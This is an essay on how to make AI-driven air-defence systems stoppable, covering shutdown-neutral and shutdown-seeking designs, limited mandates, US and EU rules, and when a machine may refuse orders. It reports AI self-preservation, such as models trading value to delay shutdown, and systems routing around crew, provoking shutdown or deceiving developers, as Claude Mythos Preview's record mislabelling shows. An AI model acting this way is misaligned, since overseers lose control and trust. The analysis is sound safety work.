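| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% / 75.4% | 92.9% / 71.2% |

The training improved every model's results, and added randomness alone doesn't explain the effect, because random answers would not have pushed Qwen well below 50 percent. But in the main test, all four models still gave something up to delay shutdown about two-thirds of the time or more. The models were also making written choices about office work, with no real shutdown to avoid.

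This design is unusually hard to apply to defence because a system under attack needs to give weight to its own survival. Suppose an anti-radiation missile has a 50 percent chance of hitting the northern radar. If the radar is hit, it helps to stop only ten attackers that night, and if it survives, it helps to stop 100. Going silent for a few minutes means stopping one fewer attacker either way, but cuts the chance of a hit to 5 percent. Silence raises the average number of attackers stopped from 55 to 94.5, so any commander would order it. A neutral system would keep transmitting, because silence means one fewer attacker stopped whether or not the missile hits. Cullen and colleagues explain in the first version of the paper that neutral agents act roughly as if they were certain that they couldn't affect their chances of shutdown.

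Engineers could train the system to be neutral only about stops that the crew orders, but it would then again have to distinguish the crew from the enemy. They could also leave missile evasion to a separate fixed routine, which would have the same faults as other built-in protective functions.

The design in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create other agents that resist shutdown. One participant in the paper's online discussion concedes this, but argues that people would probably notice these other agents because a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide them.

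### Systems whose goal is to be shut down

Another design gives the system the goal of being shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an early model, by Martin and colleagues in 2016, in which the agent shuts itself down as soon as it can. Such an agent would be safe but would do no work.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, but keeping shutdown out of its reach so that it has a reason to work. The shutdown button could be locked in a safe with a code too hard for the AI to crack, and the AI offered access in exchange for useful work. If it learns to hack, it will open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal also acts as a tripwire for a dangerous ability. Such a system also has less reason to keep adding safeguards for its goal, because it can't act after it shuts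 down, whereas a defence mandate is never finished.

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) suggests making shutdown an AI's primary goal and useful work its fallback. The AI sits inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between it and the outside world. The inner one is deliberately weak, and the shutdown button lies just beyond it. Any ability that would worry the designers should also give the AI a way to shut itself down. For example, an AI that gained free access to the internet could shut down at once by visiting a particular web page. The argument is theoretical, and the paper reports no experiments.

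Neither paper considers an enemy, who would also want the system shut down. If the crew promises to switch the border system off on Sunday if it works well, the system might estimate a 90 percent chance that they will. An enemy could offer to destroy its computers tonight with a missile that has a 95 percent chance of success. The system might then leave a gap in the radar cover to let the missile through, because the enemy's offer gives a higher chance of shutdown. The enemy could also work out how to escape the inner sandbox and broadcast the method on a frequency that the system monitors.

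Designers could define the goal more narrowly, as shutdown by the crew's own signed order. Destruction by a missile would then prevent the system from achieving its goal, so it would have a reason both to protect itself from the enemy and to accept shutdown by the crew. This suits a weapon better than either original version. But an order signed by an enemy with the crew's stolen key would satisfy the goal just as well, so the system would also have a reason to help the enemy steal the key.

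Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that values shutdown too highly may also do harm on purpose so that people press the shutdown button. For the border system, the surest way to make the crew press it might be to fire at an airliner.

Goldstein and Robinson think designers can manage the risk that an AI built to want shutdown will misbehave to get it. If an AI that makes pictures of cute animals starts producing disturbing ones so that people will switch it off, they can do so, adjust its incentives and try again. They also suggest a slow shutdown, which cuts the AI's computing power until it can barely function but withholds the full shutdown it wants. Neither answer works well for a weapon, because trying again can't undo an airliner crash and a crew facing a misbehaving launcher needs to stop it fast. It might be better to disarm the launchers immediately and leave the computer running.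 The system would then lose its weapons without getting the shutdown it wants, so it would gain nothing by provoking the crew.

Military stops are often temporary. Goldstein and Robinson note that a system seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences so that nobody can disable it permanently while it is off. They concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may also resist attempts to remove its goal, so a crew that could stop the system might still be unable to correct it.

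Conitzer warns that a country could rely on the system for years and then suddenly lose its protection if the system finds a way to shut itself down. Going back to an older version may not help if the method came from a widely publicised discovery, because the older version could use it too. He suggests puzzles that an AI either solves at once or never solves, so that a surprise years later is less likely. In air defence, every site running the same software could shut down within the same hour.

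### Mandates limited in time, place and means

The border system has an incentive to resist shutdown partly because its task is open-ended, so designers can also limit the task. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* mentions a 2022 proposal by Dalrymple for goals with a time limit, which would make an agent prefer to shut down after some period. Goldstein and Robinson likewise think that an AI whose goals have a date attached may be less prone to taking endless extra precautions, though it might still take them if it is unsure what time it is.

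Suppose ten attackers come each hour, the planner's score stops counting when its mandate expires, and nothing replaces the system after a stop. If switching to the relay lowers the score by five attackers, the switch is worthwhile only while more than 20 are still to come, because 0.25 × 20 = 5. The planner therefore gains nothing by switching in the last two hours of its mandate. Once the crew has given a stop order, the switch is worthwhile while more than about 5.3 attackers are still to come, which is roughly half an hour's worth. A mandate that the crew renewed every 30 minutes would remove the incentive in both cases. Short mandates would help less if the loss from switching also shrank as the time ran out.

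The drawback is that an enemy can wait for the mandate to expire. If the launchers stop firing whenever a renewal fails to arrive, half an hour of jamming disarms them. A false satellite time signal could do the same by making a mandate seem to have expired. A planner with a short horizon also gains nothing by saving interceptors for the next half hour, so the crew would have to set aside a reserve that the planner can't use.

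Geographic limits restrict where the system may act. The mandate might cover a strip 40 kilometres deep, with interceptors that destroy themselves if they leave it. This would keep the system from extending its defence into a neighbouring country, but enemy aircraft could launch their missiles from 41 kilometres away. The limit must also cover the system's actions as well as its goal, or the system could gather resources from outside the strip, as in Bostrom's example.

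Some designs limit the system's means of resisting its operators. Engineers could put a switch in the power supply to the launch motors that no software can reach, and keep the planner from editing its own settings or choosing its own radio links. These limits work whether the resistance comes from a restart timer, a plan or a learned habit, because they don't depend on the system's goals. But the system may need some of the same tools against the enemy. The ability to reroute its radio links, for example, makes it harder to jam but may also let it bypass the crew. Saboteurs could also use the power switch.

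Engineers could cap how much the system may do without new permission. With a limit of four launches, a battery that ignored a stop order could fire at most four more interceptors. But an enemy who knew the limit could use up those launches by sending four cheap drones ahead of a missile, so the crew would have to be able to raise the limit quickly.

Soares and colleagues warn against relying on limits of this kind for very capable systems, which might find ways around barriers that look secure to people. A planner that only matches interceptors to missiles is unlikely to do that. A language model that writes the commander's briefings is a harder case because it could use them to argue for looser limits.

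### What a stoppable system costs

Thorstad argues that such designs have a high *safety tax*, meaning that they give up a lot of performance for safety. His example is a small grid game used by Cullen and colleagues, in which an agent collects coins. The game lasts two moves, but pressing a button adds three more. An ordinary agent often learns to press the button and collect both coins, while an agent with Thornley's preferences presses it only about half the time. The game's designer can make the resulting loss arbitrarily large by adding more coins that the agent can reach in the longer game.

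Thorstad compares the agent to a person who reasons that, whether he goes to jail or stays free, he would be richer if he hadn't paid his taxes, so he shouldn't pay them. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. The agent similarly ignores that its own choices affect how long it can keep working.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that its game-playing agents learned about as quickly as ordinary ones and scored 11 or 17 percent higher on new games, depending on the training algorithm. But these scores measure how well an agent uses the time it chose, so they don't count the coins it missed by choosing less time. Thornley argues that neutral agents can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but Cullen and colleagues leave testing this for future work.

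A stronger reply is that people can choose how long the system runs. If a longer watch is worth having, the crew can order one, and the neutral system will work hard throughout it. Neutrality then reduces performance mainly when the system must use up resources to survive and nobody has time to decide for it. Such cases are rare in an office, but a radar facing an anti-radiation missile is one.

Thorstad accepts that some safety taxes are justified, for example to protect privacy, but objects that people may accept excessive ones if they overestimate how likely AI systems are to resist. A defence ministry can partly avoid this disagreement by starting with measures that barely reduce performance, such as a separate power switch. Making a system neutral about its own destruction, by contrast, could cause it to lose a battle.

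Goldstein and Robinson warn that if a safety method is expensive, some competing firms will do without it, and that even a few could create serious risks. They suggest using shutdown-seeking systems during development and giving the deployed versions other goals. This avoids most of the expense but leaves the deployed systems without the tripwire.

Two hostile neighbours might each have to choose between a stoppable air-defence system and one that performs slightly better but may ignore a stop order. In this example, a country gains 8 points for having the better defence, loses 10 for having the worse one, and loses 5 for owning a system that may not stop. If both buy stoppable systems, each scores 0. A country that switches alone scores 8 − 5 = 3, and its neighbour scores −10. The neighbour then does better by switching too, which leaves both at −5, worse off than if neither had switched.

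If governments took the risk more seriously and deducted 12 points for owning a system that may not stop, each country would do better with a stoppable one whatever its neighbour did. A deduction that large could well be justified, since a system that ignores its crew may shoot down its own side's aircraft or break a ceasefire. But governments see weak performance in every exercise, and may not see a system ignore a stop order until a war.

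Conitzer expects similar pressure on his own proposal. If an AI keeps shutting itself down, developers may keep strengthening the inner sandbox until it goes back to work, which defeats the purpose. He sketches a proof that the method would keep people from building a dangerous AI. The proof assumes that designers foresee every dangerous ability, that abilities grow without large jumps, that the AI really does shut down when it can, and that people then stop building stronger ones. The last assumption is especially doubtful in an arms race, where each side fears that the other will continue. A legal duty to provide a means of stopping could reduce that fear, but only if each country could check that the other was complying. This would be much harder than counting launchers, because inspectors would have to examine the software inside them.

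## When law and military rules require a machine to stop, and when to refuse

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense policy better known as Directive 3000.09, is the closest thing to a requirement that American weapons have a means of being stopped. The Pentagon sets this policy for itself, so it can rewrite it, and in June 2026 the president ordered it to do so.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

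Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The design of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, since an autonomous weapon by definition needs no such approval. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text doesn't require this. A commander who switches on the border system for the night, knowing what it will fire at and where, may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

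The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match its operators' intentions, and to break off or ask them for further input if it can't. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

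The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a lost radio link. The first version, from 2012, barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform from choosing new targets by itself if communications failed. The 2023 text instead lists degraded communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of "failure", which designers must make rare and limited in its effects. A drone built to pick its own targets once jammed would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need the senior review described below. But the directive does not require a weapon to stop attacking when its link fails, and it says that reducing failures does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

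The directive treats loss of control mainly as interference by "unauthorized parties", and calls for anti-tamper measures and cybersecurity to counter it. It doesn't mention software that works around its own crew. But it does require testers to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior" and to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it. The planner that sent its launch commands through a slow relay could pass an inspection of its controls, because the crew's clearly labelled stop button would work on the main link. Only a test on the backup route would reveal the fault.

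Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The main exemption covers supervised systems that fire only at equipment and defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks. If American forces ran the border system, it would probably be exempt when shooting at missiles aimed at a staffed radar station, but probably not when defending a whole province against piloted aircraft. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a section on notification of waivers, which AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

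*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI did not always adhere closely to the Pentagon's AI guidelines. This is a reason not to assume from the directive that every such weapon has a working off switch, though it doesn't show that any of them lacks one.

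### The rewrite, and what counts as a weapon

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or materially change a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A remote off switch held by the manufacturer would therefore count as a weakness, even if it was meant as a safety measure. This is sensible for a weapon, since a thief could steal the manufacturer's key as easily as the crew's.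 But it also leaves fewer people outside the chain of command who could stop a system if those inside it can't.

Opinions differ on how worrying the rewrite is. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that an enemy might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems, and that allies might then restrict American access to their bases and airspace. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. He expects the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons in their own interest. His expectation is plausible for faults that show up in exercises, but less so for a stop order that fails only under jamming.

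The more technical argument is about what counts as a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that people still read the directive as if it covered drones and missiles, although the lethal decision increasingly happens in the software that assigns their targets. The paper calls for the definition to include such software explicitly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, agrees there is a gap but thinks an update would be enough. The House Armed Services Committee would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

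The choice of wording matters less than it seems for the border system, because its planner selects tracks and launches interceptors. It therefore meets the existing definition whether or not anyone thinks of it as a weapon. The language model that briefs the commander doesn't meet that definition, since it neither selects nor fires at targets. CSIS's proposed definition would also exclude it, but the same paper also proposes covering any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That phrase would include the language model, along with much ordinary staff software.

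### Proposals in Congress and a new command

On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that, under the bill, operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or stop it. The system must have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and keep records of how it selected its targets. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, and set up a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

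That record might be the most useful part, because it could provide the missing evidence about ignored stop orders. The draft is also firmer about intervention than the directive is. But it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it relies on a testing office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. NOTUS reported in June that the bill had not yet reached the Senate floor and still did not specify what human judgment would look like. The House committee's version differs, so the two chambers would have to agree on one text before any of these rules became law.

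Meanwhile the Pentagon is organising to use more of these weapons. In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the scattered drone programmes under a single four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a plan to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach initial capability by 1 October. Creating such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing authorities if Congress doesn't act. The approved mission is to build unmanned forces quickly and cheaply and to win "the cost exchange", and it doesn't include control over the machines. The directive would still bind the command, but its officers will presumably be judged first on how many machines they field and how quickly.

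### A duty to make machines stoppable

European law is more explicit about stopping, though not for weapons. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The act exempts systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes, so this requirement applies to software that screens job applicants but not to software that runs air defences. The American directive does cover weapons, but it has no equivalent requirement for a safe state. Reaching a safe state is the difficult part of stopping a battery that already has interceptors in the air.

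Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that providing a button is the easy part of any duty to stop a machine. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, although it worked and anyone was allowed to use it. He died ten days later.

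Perez therefore treats stopping as an institution with four parts: what can be interrupted, who has the authority to do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts. An escalator needs little of this, but a chemical plant has to shut down in sequence, and a railway has to stop one train without another hitting it. AI agents are harder still to stop, because control is divided among many parties, a stop in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere, and the system may work around the stop. The border system shares some of the railway's problems and may share some of the AI agents' too. The rules have to specify whether a technician who sees one launcher tracking an airliner may disarm it or must first persuade the crew.

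To see how often people stop harmful AI, Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the technical means in cases of physical harm and AI agents, and the legal authority in cases of economic, societal and information harm. The 80 percent is probably too high for AI in general, since a fault that somebody catches early seldom becomes a recorded incident. The difference between the kinds of harm is more informative, and it suggests that people need better technical means of stopping a weapon before they need new legal powers to do so.

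Perez surveyed 40 laws and other governance instruments. Seven contained binding requirements to stop, and none fully covered how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. The lack of full rules on resuming would matter in a ceasefire, when an order to rearm may be as dangerous as a failure to disarm.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where it can be halted, emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on, and safeguards in case the stop fails. Regulators and independent evaluators would have access to the evidence. In air defence, more stopping points would protect the crew against a single failure but give saboteurs more places to attack. The American memorandum would not rule out a stopping point at a contractor's data centre that the government had approved.

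### Whether a person with a veto is enough

In September 2026 CNN reported that, during the war with Iran, the US military had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report indicated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to write the report, which was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already in the air when somebody discovered the error, and one of CNN's sources believed it had almost started a war. The case tests an assumption behind much of the debate in Washington, that a person who can say no is a sufficient safeguard.

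Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, attributes the near miss to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook problems it hasn't flagged. People were involved at every stage, but those who prepared the boarding relied on a report they had no obvious reason to doubt. Keating contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false. Petrov had his own reason to doubt the warning, since a real first strike would hardly begin with so few missiles.

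The diagnosis is likely but unproven. CNN didn't report how the analyst used the AI or how the error was discovered. If a person found it, the case also shows human control working, though late. Boarding a ship also takes hours, which leaves time to check again, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute.

A human veto can also weaken when officers must approve many targets quickly. According to Keating, American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the approvals without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each. One of the strikes hit a school, probably because of outdated data, and killed more than 150 people. On 16 September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not ensure control over such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,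 critics warn*).

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. He authorised fire because radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. The fire hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers, and Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software might have flagged a contradiction in time, but he still wants a person to make the lethal decision because close combat depends on reading intentions and context, which he argues AI cannot do.

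This is a good argument for human judgment on a city street, but Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where sensors face less clutter. The border system operates in such airspace. The Tornado was also in structured airspace, but the battery lacked a working identification code and a good link to headquarters. A person with a veto could have saved the aircraft only with better information or more time.

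Accountability is a separate reason for keeping people in charge, and it applies even if they are no more accurate than the machine. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by writing into law the human role in decisions about force. But a veto works on one launch at a time, and only if the operator notices what is wrong with it, while a stop order can rest on a general suspicion. For example, a crew that has seen two strange classifications in an hour can order the system to hold fire before anyone knows the cause.

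### The soldier's duty to disobey

So far the concern has been a machine that does too much. A machine may also receive orders that nobody should carry out, and military law already expects soldiers to recognise some of them.

In October 1956 Israeli border police shot dead nearly 50 Arab villagers near Kafr Qasim as they came home from work. The villagers were breaking a curfew they had not heard about, and the police were following orders. An Israeli court convicted several of the officers. It held that soldiers must not obey orders so plainly unlawful that a black flag seems to fly above them.

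The statute of the International Criminal Court has a similar rule. A subordinate who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. American military law presumes that orders are lawful, except for patently illegal ones, such as an order to commit a crime.

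The word "manifestly" keeps the duty narrow. Suppose the border system receives 10,000 orders to fire, ten of them unlawful. If it refuses every order that looks unlawful, it might catch nine of the ten but also wrongly refuse 1 percent of the lawful orders, or about 100. Fewer than one in 12 of its refusals would then be justified. If it refuses only blatant cases, it might catch just five of the ten but wrongly refuse only one lawful order, so five of its six refusals would be justified.

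### AI that follows the law, or refuses a coup

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents in high-stakes roles, such as government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. The agents would refuse to break a broad set of rules, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when ordered to. This duty would be broader than the soldier's. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary, because current models can read and reason about laws as written. They would place legal duties on the agents directly.

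Fear of prison gives human subordinates a reason to refuse unlawful orders. Software has no such fear, so a government that replaced its officials and soldiers with obedient machines would lose a check on its own conduct, even if it repealed no laws.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply this reasoning to seizures of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991, members of a Soviet special forces unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A force of machines loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle. The three recommend rules against AI helping with a coup, audits to find loyalties hidden in a model, and arrangements that keep any small group from controlling the most capable systems alone.

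The main objection to both proposals is that they have the machine judge its commanders. Courts can review a soldier's refusal and punish the soldier if it was wrong, but they can't punish an AI system, and one legal error could disable every launcher that runs the same software. An enemy could also trigger a refusal deliberately, for example by having its bombers transmit an airliner's identification code. In a real coup, both sides may claim to be the lawful government, as Japan's rebel officers might have done in 1945, and the software would have to choose between them.

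Companies and governments may also disagree about who decides what a machine should refuse to do. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic in early 2026 after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use". Each side could object that the other was claiming a decision that belonged to someone else, such as Congress.

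A legislature could partly answer the objection by fixing in advance a few refusals that require little judgment of anyone's motives. The border system might refuse to fire at any target over the country's own cities unless the defence ministry and a second authority had both signed the order. It would only have to check that both signatures were valid, not decide whether a coup was under way. But such a rule would not stop a plot that both signatories had joined.

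### May refuse to fire, must never resist stopping

A simple rule would combine these demands by allowing the system to refuse to fire but forbidding it to resist being stopped. Anthropic takes much the same position in its constitution for Claude, which describes how its models should behave. Under it, a model may decline a task as a conscientious objector but may not lie, commit sabotage or escape to avoid correction.

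The argument for letting a machine refuse to fire but not refuse to stop is that people can usually make up for a refusal to fire. If the battery won't fire at a track, the crew can fire by hand or ask another battery, but they may have no way to stop a battery that keeps firing. The rule also depends less on the machine's judgment, because a misreading of the law can keep the system from acting but can't permit it to keep fighting.

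A refusal can kill as many people as a launch. If the battery mistakes a missile for an airliner and refuses to fire, the missile gets through. A manual override lets the crew fire anyway, but it also lets a crew that intends a crime commit it. One compromise is to let a second officer outside the crew confirm the order, so that a refusal delays the launch and alerts someone else. When a missile is eight seconds from impact, there is no time for a second officer, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the crew or the machine prevails.

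The rule's second weakness is that a system that never resists correction must also accept changes to its settings, including the ones that determine when it refuses. Plotters with a valid key and enough time could remove its objection to firing on the capital. The refusal therefore protects mainly against people who don't have time to change the settings, unless changing them requires signatures the plotters don't have. A system that deceived its overseers to protect its refusals would break the rule for a good cause, as Claude Mythos Preview did when it mislabelled records to keep developers from training refusals away.

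Plotters may also want the system to do nothing. A mutinous commander might order the border defences to stand down so that transport aircraft can bring in troops, and under the rule the system would obey. Making it harder to order a stop, for example by requiring a second signature, would hinder the mutineers, but it would also delay a crew that sees the system firing at an airliner. A better arrangement might let any authorised person stop the system at once, but alert every level of command and allow the government to rearm it quickly.

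The rule should also treat a refusal as resistance when the system uses it to prevent a shutdown. For example, a system might announce that it will not fire at incoming missiles until the crew cancels its shutdown.

### When stopping leaves people undefended

The hardest case for the rule comes when the crew has ordered the system to hold fire while friendly aircraft return, and a missile appears on course for a town. If the system obeys, the people it exists to protect may die.

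Suppose that obeying a mistaken stop order leads to 100 deaths in the town, and that ignoring a sound one kills the 150 people aboard an airliner. When the system classifies a stop order as mistaken, ignoring the order saves lives on average only if such classifications are right more than 150/250, or 60 percent, of the time. If they were right in eight cases out of ten, always obeying in those ten cases would lead to 800 deaths and always resisting to 300, so a rule of always obeying would result in 500 more deaths.

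Nobody would know that the judgments were right eight times out of ten, though, because such cases are rare. Even a record of eight correct judgments in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The record would also come from situations that no enemy had arranged. Once an enemy learned that the system ignores a stop order when a missile is heading for a town, it could create false radar tracks to keep the launchers firing during a ceasefire or while friendly aircraft were overhead.

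A country may also leave a town undefended on purpose. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions lets it declare a place near the front a non-defended locality, which the enemy may occupy but must not attack. The protection lapses if anyone there keeps fighting. A launcher that kept defending such a town after an order to stop could make the town lawful to attack again.

The crew can avoid some of these conflicts by giving a more specific order. "Hold fire except at ballistic missiles heading for the town" lets the system defend the town without disobeying anyone. They could agree on such exceptions in peacetime, when they have time to consider how an enemy might fake the conditions for each one. The system can also sound an alarm, show the missile's predicted point of impact and ask the crew to lift the order. It should give the same warning whether or not its goals favor firing, because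 exaggerating the danger would be another way to resist the order.

Sometimes the crew will have left no exception and will either still say no after hearing the warning or be unable to answer in time. Under the rule, the launchers then don't fire, and the missile may hit the town. The commanders who gave the order are responsible for that, along with whoever decided that the system would not be allowed to ignore it.
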